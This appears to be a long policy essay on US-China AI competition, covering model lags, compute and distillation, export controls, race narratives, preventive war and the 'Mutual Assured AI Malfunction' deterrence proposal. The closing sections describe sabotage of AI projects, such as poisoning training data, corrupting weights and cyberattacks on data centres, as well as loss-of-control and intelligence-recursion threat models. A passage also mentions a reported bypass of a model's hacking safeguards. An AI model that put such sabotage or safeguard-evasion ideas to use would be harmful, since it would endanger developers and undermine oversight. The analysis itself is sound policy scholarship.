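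Some of the remaining difference comes from how "caught up" is defined. For its four-month figure, Epoch says an open-weight model has caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scoring. This test is generous because a model can pass it while probably being worse. If Epoch instead requires the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the estimate rises to six months.

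A government worried about criminals should watch the open-weight lag, because anyone can download an open-weight model and strip out its safeguards, whatever country it came from. To assess Chinese military power, it needs to know the national lag, which also takes into account models that Chinese companies have not released.

### Compute, money and chips

China trails the United States by months in model quality but by much more in hardware. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China and produces about 50 times as much, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The second ratio presumably credits chips to the country of the firm that designs them, since Taiwan manufactures most of Nvidia's. Chinese companies narrow the gap by buying American chips and by renting them in other countries, mostly Malaysia and Singapore. Any national total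 therefore depends on whether one counts chips by location, owner or user.

Individual models show the same imbalance. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as many. Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative, so the ratio could be well off. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and still scored within two points of it.

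Funding and revenue are equally lopsided. Stanford's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. These figures leave out Chinese state funds, which would narrow the gap by an amount that outsiders don't know well. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, while Amazon said it would invest about $100 billion in 2025 alone. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, partly because the Chinese companies give away most of their best models.

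A shortage of chips also limits how many experiments a laboratory can run and how many customers it can serve. Qian cites this shortage and salaries of about an eighth of the American level as reasons Chinese companies struggle to attract researchers from the United States.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, records the answers and, where possible, the reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. The technique is common and often legitimate. DeepSeek used it openly in 2025 to make small versions of its own R1 model. The dispute is about developers who distill a competitor's model in violation of its terms of service.

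Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months. On 21 July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration was finding evidence that Chinese companies had built their models on American ones, and that it did not condone intellectual property theft (Asia Times, 2026).

Ahmed reports that several Chinese laboratories deny the charge. DeepSeek gave the most specific answer in 2025, when its paper on R1 went through peer review at *Nature*. Its researchers said they had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its underlying model could contain text generated by OpenAI's models. Global Times, a Party newspaper, responded by attributing American alarm to the strength of China's open models and said Washington was trying to prolong its advantage for as long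 as possible.

Outsiders cannot tell from what both sides have published whether the Chinese companies trained their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic can see who sends it messages but not what they do with the answers, so heavy use by a company of Alibaba's size might be ordinary programming. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. A denial without evidence is easy to make, and the Chinese companies have not opened their training data to inspection.

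Nobody knows how much distillation contributes either. 80,000 Hours reports an expectation among researchers that China's shortage of compute should put it about 13 months behind, and a measured lag of about six and a half. It attributes the difference to distillation, citing an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that copying closes about half the gap and is worth four times as many chips. These numbers fit a simple rule in which the lag grows by 3.25 months whenever the American advantage in compute doubles:

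- with 16 times the compute, 3.25 × log₂ 16 = 13 months;
- with 4 times the compute, 3.25 × log₂ 4 = 6.5 months.

"Half the gap" and "four times the chips" look like the same estimate stated in two ways, so they should not count as two pieces of evidence. The argument also depends on ruling out other explanations, and clever engineering, a favourable choice of benchmarks and uncounted rented chips could each explain part of the missing six and a half months.

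One possible trace of distillation in the test results is that K3 did much worse on cyber attacks than on general rankings. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. American companies block most requests for help with such attacks, so a model that learned from their models' answers would have had few examples to copy. But a model would show the same pattern if its developer had put little effort into computer security.

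### What Chinese companies and leaders want

The heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI or something more advanced. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that AGI was the company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was its primary aim in AI, and that September he presented a roadmap to artificial superintelligence. Such statements attract staff and investors in China, as they do in the United States, but Alibaba has also put a good deal of money toward its goal.

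In studies at CSET, William Hannas and colleagues argue that the state is interested in AGI too. For *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), they read Chinese research papers and found many scientists who doubt that language models alone can lead to general intelligence. State-backed institutes are pursuing other routes, such as AI modelled on the brain and AI that learns by acting in the physical world. If Hannas and colleagues are right, comparing chatbots could miss the Chinese project that matters most. But China's government funds a great deal of research, and scientists everywhere describe their work in grand terms when they want funding. State support for a few institutes does not amount to a national drive for AGI.

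The main policy documents focus on using AI in industry. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Both targets measure adoption, so China could meet them with models well behind the frontier. The Central Committee's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for using AI throughout the economy and for China to lead in its industrial applications. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June 2026 that the country's advantage lay in having more factories and more uses for AI, and had never lain in building the largest model.

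Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, goes further in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), writing that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. That is right only if the Politburo's 2023 phrase meant general-purpose AI rather than AGI. But Lu doesn't deny that China wants AGI. He contrasts an American path, which concentrates resources on ever stronger models, with a Chinese "pathway toward AGI" that first builds computing networks and spreads AI through the economy.

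The evidence supports only the conclusion that some Chinese companies seek AGI and that the government's published priority is to put AI to use. That priority might reflect what China can do now more than what it wants to do. A country short of advanced chips has good reason to emphasize using AI in factories, and could change its emphasis if it had more chips. Chinese companies' habit of publishing model weights is harder to reconcile with a secret race, because a state that expected the first owner of superintelligence to dominate everyone else would be unlikely to let its companies give their best work to the Americans. Researchers can watch for signs of a change, such as an end to these releases or an order that puts most of the country's scarce chips into one project.

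### Whether belief in a race can create one

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI risk at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race to superintelligence between the United States and China is largely a story told in the West, and that telling it could make it true. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. There is little evidence that China's government is trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate other states.
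2. Influential Americans nevertheless say that it is, and call for more speed and fewer rules.
3. Chinese leaders hear this and see American policy change accordingly. They may conclude that the United States wants to dominate them.
4. They then have a reason to start the programme that the Americans had imagined.

He had already argued in a 2018 paper with Stephen Cave that the rhetoric of a race is a danger separate from the race itself, because it creates fear and makes it harder for the two sides to talk. An American example of the second step came in November 2024, when a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI.

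The "missile gap" is a plausible precedent for a false belief about a rival's capability feeding an arms race. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 American intelligence had found only a handful of Soviet launchers, fewer than the United States had. The United States still built about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union expanded its own force through the 1960s. Both sides also had other motives, so the episode is weaker evidence that a false belief can start an arms race.

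Those who think the race is real can answer that Ó hÉigeartaigh demands more evidence than is reasonable, since a Chinese programme for superintelligence might well be secret. Intentions can also change quickly, while data centres take years to build, so a cautious government plans for what a rival could do. The competition also doesn't depend on American rhetoric. In the same collection as Lu's essay, Qi Haotian writes that China and the United States each see the other as their main competitor in military AI and that neither is likely to hold back. He warns that they could "win the race but lose security".

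Part of the disagreement is about what the word "race" covers. The United States and China compete over military AI, markets and technical standards. Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the narrower claim that they are racing to build superintelligence. The military evidence doesn't establish that claim, since an army can want better drones without wanting superintelligence, and his position on it is currently better supported than the opposing one. The least well supported part of his case is that American rhetoric affects Chinese policy. To test this, researchers would need to find Chinese officials citing American talk of a race as grounds for a decision, and show that they would have decided otherwise without it.

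### China as an argument against regulation

Officials in Washington invoke the AI race with China mainly in arguments about domestic law. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". A December 2025 executive order against state AI laws also cited a race with adversaries. 80,000 Hours notes that Sacks also pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's sales abroad, which is hard to reconcile with his concern about such a narrow lead.

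Public statements and diplomacy do not always match. On 24 September 2026, before meeting Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A few hours later, Xi said that AI must always stay under human control. That same week, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a channel for warnings about AI incidents (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). In November, he said that competing with China was compatible with working together on AI's risks (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

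Qian calls the argument "but China" and thinks it survives because the people who make it keep changing the subject. When benchmarks show China behind, they turn to its electricity, data or talent. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its developers are short of the chips and memory that would use it. The Chinese government can collect a great deal of data, but developers in both countries train largely on the same internet, of which only about 1.1% is in Chinese. Qian also asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with regulation, and none had a clear answer. If no lead is large enough, the argument always rules out slowing down, whatever China does.

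Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the same argument to set a limit on any slowdown. He wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, or Chinese projects will overtake them. If America leads by seven months, a four-month pause would leave it three months ahead, provided Chinese companies kept up their normal pace, which they might not do for long. If they depend heavily on distillation, they could keep closing the gap while there were stronger American models to copy, but to pull ahead they would have to rely on their own work, with far fewer chips. Amodei's limit is therefore probably about right for when China would draw level, but too strict for when it would pull ahead.

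## What restrictions on chips and model access do

Chinese developers are short of chips partly because the United States restricts what they can buy. These restrictions are export controls, which are legal limits on selling or giving access to goods, software or services abroad, and they are the main tool the United States uses to keep its lead in AI. How much they add to that lead depends on how many chips Chinese companies still smuggle, rent or make, which outsiders can only estimate.

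### How a chip control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules. Each rule specifies an item, the places or customers it can't be sent to without a licence, and how BIS will treat licence applications. BIS normally refuses applications under a "presumption of denial" and weighs each one under case-by-case review.

For AI chips, BIS relies mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

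American law also applies to chips made abroad. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that "foreign direct product" rules can cover goods with no American parts if their makers used American technology, software or essential equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses at least one of these, so BIS can forbid TSMC from making AI chips for Huawei in Taiwan.

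BIS restricts chipmaking tools too, because otherwise Chinese buyers could turn to Chinese factories. It has revised the controls repeatedly since 2022, often to close a gap that companies had found:

- In October 2022, BIS restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the tools to make them. BIS (2023) gave the aim as slowing China's military modernisation and surveillance. The chip limit applied only to chips that also had fast links to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, a version with slower links. DeepSeek trained its "$6 million" model on H800s.
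- In October 2023, BIS dropped link speed from the test and added a limit on performance density, which is TPP relative to chip area. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that this was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips. The new rules also covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400, to fit under the limits.
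- In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to more foreign-made tools and to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts. A companion rule added 140 organisations, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List of restricted customers.
- In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required licences for chip exports worldwide. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it.
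- In April 2025, the Trump administration required licences for the H20 and so halted its sale to China. It reversed course in July.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, which has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, qualifies for this review, but Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not.

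Sellers must certify that exports will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test at least a sample of each shipment. Sellers may export to China no more than half as many units of a product as they sell for use in the United States. If American customers had bought a million H200s, Chinese customers could buy up to 500,000, which together have as much processing power as 3.3 million H20s.

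The rule did not guarantee any sales. In February 2026, Nvidia's finance chief said the US government had approved small quantities of H200 chips for Chinese customers, but the company had earned nothing from them yet and did not know whether the Chinese government would allow the imports.

### Rented computing

Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 discussion *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

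BIS restricted this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. That is equivalent to about 760 H200s. Running at 40% of their top speed, those chips would take a little over seven months to match the computing that Epoch estimates went into Kimi K2.5.

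A customer cannot avoid the limit by spreading one training run over several sites, because BIS counts linked data centres as one. Smaller jobs on unconnected sites may still fit under the limit.

The rule makes suppliers responsible for knowing who uses the chips. If a foreign data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever their use, unless the recipient is American-owned and the supplier reports the shipment. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

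The rule may not survive a court challenge. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS also supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale therefore doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule.

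### Limits on access to models

A government can also restrict the models themselves, by controlling exports of their weights or who may use them. The 2025 Diffusion Rule included the first American control on weights, which covered some advanced closed models. The November 2026 rule repealed it.

The US government first controlled the use of particular models on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

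Anthropic believed the reason was a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against misuse in hacking. It said the examples it had seen were minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders have only the company's account.

Commerce allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, the commerce secretary wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. So Washington used a law about foreigners to get safety commitments from an American company. The order also did not distinguish China from allies. Read literally, it barred British staff at UK AISI, which had helped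 test Fable's safeguards before release.

The order was too brief to show much about how access limits affect China. If distillation is worth four times as many chips, as the Institute for Progress estimated, keeping Chinese developers away from American models could matter more than many chip rules. But Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese-owned companies when, it says, Alibaba was using Claude heavily. For a limit to last, companies would have to identify their customers much more reliably.

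### Smuggling and enforcement

A typical smuggler sets up a company in a country where the chips are legal, orders servers while lying about who will use them, and ships them on to China. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in one such case. Prosecutors said the smuggling network involved had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and had relabelled some of them with the name of a fake company.

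Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 were all H100s, they had about as much processing power as a million H20s, which is roughly how many analysts thought Nvidia sold legally in China that year. At the bottom of the range, smuggling would have mattered little. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips in the three months after Washington stopped H20 sales in 2025, which makes the bottom of the range look less likely, at least for 2025.

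BIS had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia when Grunewald and Fist wrote, so it depends on sellers and foreign governments to notice diversion. The November 2026 rule puts some pressure on those governments, because Commerce may use measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

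### The Netherlands and other allies

The controls on chipmaking tools depend more on the Netherlands than on any other US ally. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. Japan restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring licences for some of ASML's older "immersion" machines that September. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes the American tool rules of October 2023 as an apparent attempt to match the two allies' controls.

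Chinese factories had time to stock up on machines between the announcement of the Dutch rules and their enforcement. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose to 46% in the third quarter of 2023. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, was already using immersion machines to produce 7-nanometre chips, which appeared in a Huawei phone that August.

Much of the harm from Chinese retaliation also falls on US allies. On 29 September 2025, BIS's Affiliates Rule extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The rule covered Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars, because its Chinese owner was on the list. The next day, the Dutch government took control of key decisions at Nexperia, citing fears that the owner was moving technology to China. Beijing then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in several countries warned that they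 might have to stop production. The Dutch government suspended its order that November.

Taiwan and South Korea have leverage over the supply of chips and memory. Taiwan began requiring licences for exports to Huawei and SMIC in June 2025. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and the December 2024 US rule applied to their products because those products use American technology. Britain has little such leverage, since it makes neither the chips nor the machines used to make them.

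### China's own chips

Chinese factories produce far less AI computing power than Nvidia does. In June 2025, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In December 2025, Chris McGuire estimated for the Council on Foreign Relations that Huawei was producing about 5% as much total processing power as Nvidia, and that this figure would fall to about 2% by 2027 because Nvidia was growing faster. McGuire worked on export controls in the Biden White House and argues for keeping them, but his forecast is consistent with the 50-fold American advantage in production that 80,000 Hours reports.

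Huawei also had a stock of foreign parts. CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for Huawei's Ascend chips after receiving the orders through other companies. Huawei's better Ascend chip uses two dies. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* required factories to check more carefully whom they were making chips for. The research firm SemiAnalysis says memory may now limit Huawei more than dies do. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Beijing wanted Washington to relax its memory controls as part of a trade deal, which suggests that those controls were working.

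China may not lack the best lithography machines for long. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a working prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine but had not yet made chips with it. The government's target for making chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

### Beijing's response and rare earths

Beijing argues that Washington stretches the idea of national security to hold back China's development. It challenged the 2022 controls at the World Trade Organization, and its foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November 2026 rule, according to Global Times (2026).

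Beijing has also discouraged companies from buying the American chips that US rules allow them to have. In 2025, regulators questioned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in its H20 chip, and Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips. This helps Huawei but hurts Chinese AI developers, and suggests that China's leaders put long-term independence ahead of faster progress now.

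China's strongest countermeasure is its control of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and chipmaking machines. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths used in magnets, according to the International Energy Agency. In April 2025 it responded to American tariffs by requiring licences for seven rare earths, and Ford briefly closed a Chicago factory for lack of magnets.

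On 9 October 2025, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, Beijing announced much broader limits. They covered foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1% by value of certain Chinese rare earths. Licence applications for use in advanced chips, or in AI with possible military uses, would face individual review. The rules resembled the American foreign direct product rules.

Three weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed to suspend both measures for a year. The American suspension lasts until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders have since extended their wider trade truce to 10 January 2027. China kept the April licensing system. The episode showed that Beijing could make Washington suspend an export control within weeks, so future controls will probably also depend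 on how fast other countries can build their own rare-earth refineries.

### How much time a chip shortage buys

A simple formula converts a shortage of chips into months. Suppose the compute behind the best models grows *g*-fold each year, and controls leave a rival with 1/*k* of the compute it would otherwise have. The added lag *t* is the time the frontier takes to grow *k*-fold, so

*gᵗ* = *k*, which gives *t* = ln *k* / ln *g* years.

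If controls halve the rival's compute and frontier compute grows fivefold a year, the lag is ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43 years, or about five months. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same chips. If these gains are worth another threefold a year, the combined growth factor *g* is 15 and the lag is about three months.

| Rival's compute divided by | Added lag if *g* = 5 | Added lag if *g* = 15 |
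|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 3 months |
| 4 | 10 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 17 months | 10 months |

Smuggling and renting chips reduce *k*. If a rule would cut China's compute to a quarter, but smuggled and rented chips bring it back to half, those chips cancel half of the added lag.

*k* is the hardest number to estimate because nobody knows how many chips China would have without controls. If the sixteenfold American advantage in computing power would have been sixfold without them, because American companies spend more, then controls account for the remaining factor of about 2.7, which amounts to about four months at a *g* of 15.

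The formula also assumes that the rival's compute grows as fast as the frontier's. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year and the rival's only fourfold, the lag lengthens by 1.7 months every year. Controls on chipmaking tools could have this effect, since they limit how fast Chinese factories can expand. The second column assumes that the rival gets each new algorithm as soon as the leader does, so it would understate the lag if companies kept their methods secret.

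Distillation shortens the lag. A rival can also shorten it by putting most of its chips into one model, so that the shortage mainly affects its other work. The same shortage causes less delay as progress speeds up. If AI took over much of AI research and *g* rose to 100, halving a rival's compute would add less than two months to the lag.

Chinese developers describe compute as a constraint. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was chip bans, not a lack of money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, whereas OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. These accounts are consistent with each other and with the gap in hardware, though companies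 have some incentive to blame a shortage for their difficulties.

The measured seven-month lag of Chinese models doesn't show how much export controls slowed them, because the lag without controls could have been three months or still seven. A better test would compare Chinese companies that had large stocks of Nvidia chips with similar companies that didn't, but companies rarely disclose how many chips they have.

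### Whether controls make a catastrophe less likely

People who support controls because of catastrophic risk, rather than for commercial or military advantage, hope mainly that a longer lead will give American developers time to test and fix dangerous systems. In the 2013 race model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, Δ/*e*, so a longer lead allows more caution. But controls may also increase enmity, in which case safety improves only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than enmity does. For example, if controls raise the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.7, safety falls from 0.6 to about 0.57.

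The hostility caused by chip controls is hard to separate from the effects of tariffs and Taiwan. The November 2026 rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the meeting was still friendly, but this is only one case and the two leaders had other reasons to get along. The retaliation of October 2025 is better evidence, and it suggests that a new control can worsen relations quickly.

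Controls may also lower total risk by reducing the number of developers who can build dangerous systems, since the controls cover Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China. This benefit is smaller for dangers that come from using a model rather than training one, because running an open-weight model takes far fewer chips.

Chips could give Washington something to offer in return for Chinese limits on dangerous AI, and might help each side check that the other was complying. But so far Washington has used chip controls mainly to bargain over trade. It suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for rare earths, and Trump tied H200 sales to a 25% payment to the US government.

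The longer controls last, the more reason China has to replace American chips, and each replacement reduces Washington's bargaining power. Beijing wanted its own chip industry well before 2022, but Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's chips and gave local suppliers little business. In October 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95% to zero. He had an interest in ending the controls, but Huawei has clearly gained customers. China's current chip shortage probably matters more than the lost bargaining power if the most dangerous AI systems arrive within a few years. If they take 15 years, China may by then have a complete chip industry that Washington can neither restrict nor easily monitor.

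Controls can also cut contact between experts. The 2022 rules led American engineers to leave Chinese chip factories. An order like the one to Anthropic could stop foreign scientists from studying the models whose risks they are supposed to help assess. Exemptions for safety testing would avoid some of this harm without giving Chinese companies more chips.

The export rules do not require American companies to use their lead over China for safety work. Companies can use a longer lead to build more powerful systems sooner, and the White House has promoted the controls and faster AI development together. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the June 2026 order interrupted access to two models for more than two weeks, and that the government also persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Both decisions concerned security risks in particular models,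 and neither made the length of a delay depend on how far behind China was. A government that wanted the controls to improve safety would have to add that link, for example by requiring longer tests when the measured lead grew.

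## How AI could bring on or escalate a war

The United States uses export controls to lengthen its lead in AI, but a long lead may alarm the country that is behind. A state that fears what a rival will do with powerful AI could attack while it still has a chance. AI could also start or worsen a war by changing how armed forces make decisions in a crisis over another issue, such as Taiwan.

### Attacking before a rival gets too strong

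A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger, and a pre-emptive attack when the rival seems about to attack. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why rational states might fight preventive wars. A rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will make it keep that promise once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight now.

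Suppose a state thinks its rival has a chance *q* of gaining a decisive advantage if nobody interferes, and a smaller chance *r* after an attack. The state would lose *L* if the rival succeeded, and the attack would cost it *C*, including any retaliation. Attacking pays when

(*q* − *r*)*L* > *C*.

Suppose, for example, that an attack would reduce the chance of the loss the state fears, *L*, from 30% (*q*) to 10% (*r*). The attack is worthwhile only if its expected harm to the state is less than a fifth of *L*. A 25% chance of nuclear retaliation as bad as *L* would be enough to rule it out. An attack that only delays the rival lowers *r* only if the attacker uses the delay to catch up or to reach an agreement.

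The best-known preventive strikes on weapons programmes, such as Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor, hit countries that had no nuclear weapons. Iraq then put more effort into a secret programme. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*) but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

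Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, examined six ways in which AI might cause a major war and concluded in 2025 that it probably wouldn't. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, is also sceptical, and treats as hype the idea that a rival's progress towards superintelligence could open a window for a disarming strike. Leaders who attacked a nuclear power over AI would be risking their own cities on a forecast about a technology that doesn't exist yet. That makes open attack unlikely, but sabotage is much less risky, so leaders could attempt it with much less confidence in the forecast.

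### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack without being destroyed in return. Their argument depends on four premises:

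1. A state that builds superintelligence threatens other states' survival, because it could either dominate them or lose control of the system.
2. Rivals can see each other's projects well enough to tell when one becomes dangerous.
3. They can disable such a project.
4. Each of them knows that the others can and will do this.

A state that tried to get superintelligence first would then expect to lose its project, and so would not try.

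For the second premise, Hendrycks and colleagues point to weak security at AI companies, most of which a spy could penetrate through a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. For the third, they describe a ladder of attacks:

- Spies read developers' messages and learn what to target.
- Insiders or hackers secretly spoil training data, damage a model's weights or make chips fail more often.
- Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
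- Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre, which they consider unlikely to be necessary.
- The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Defending against this would be slow and expensive. By their estimate, building a data centre underground takes three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raises the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the leading AI powers, but that they have to maintain it. It recommends that each power tell the others which projects it would attack and how. It also recommends that the powers build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. Inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is keeping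 the rules, would help states avoid attacking ordinary commercial services. The paper predicts that the standoff will postpone superintelligence until states can develop it slowly under joint supervision.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Critics have disputed every premise. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt the first, since the United States and China are only months apart in AI and neither may ever get far enough ahead to dominate. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that a small lead could grow suddenly if AI took over AI research completely, which they call an intelligence recursion. They say that most leading companies are planning for this.

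A recursion is also their main red line, the step that should trigger sabotage, but outsiders may be unable to see a rival take it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out seven conditions for deterrence and identifies this as the plan's biggest weakness. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.) Companies hand research over to AI gradually, so they may not cross the line on any particular day. Developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service would know less than they do. A state could threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, but MIRI considers this circular, because the threat only works if the state can already monitor a red line.

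Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. Their example is the American power grid, which no rival has taken down even though the United States has never said precisely how it would respond. The comparison is not very convincing, because everyone can see a blackout, whereas a data centre running automated research may look from the outside like one answering customers' questions.

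Sabotage may also fail to stop a project. A company that discovers damage to a model can go back to an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. In the two tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed the projects and never halted them.

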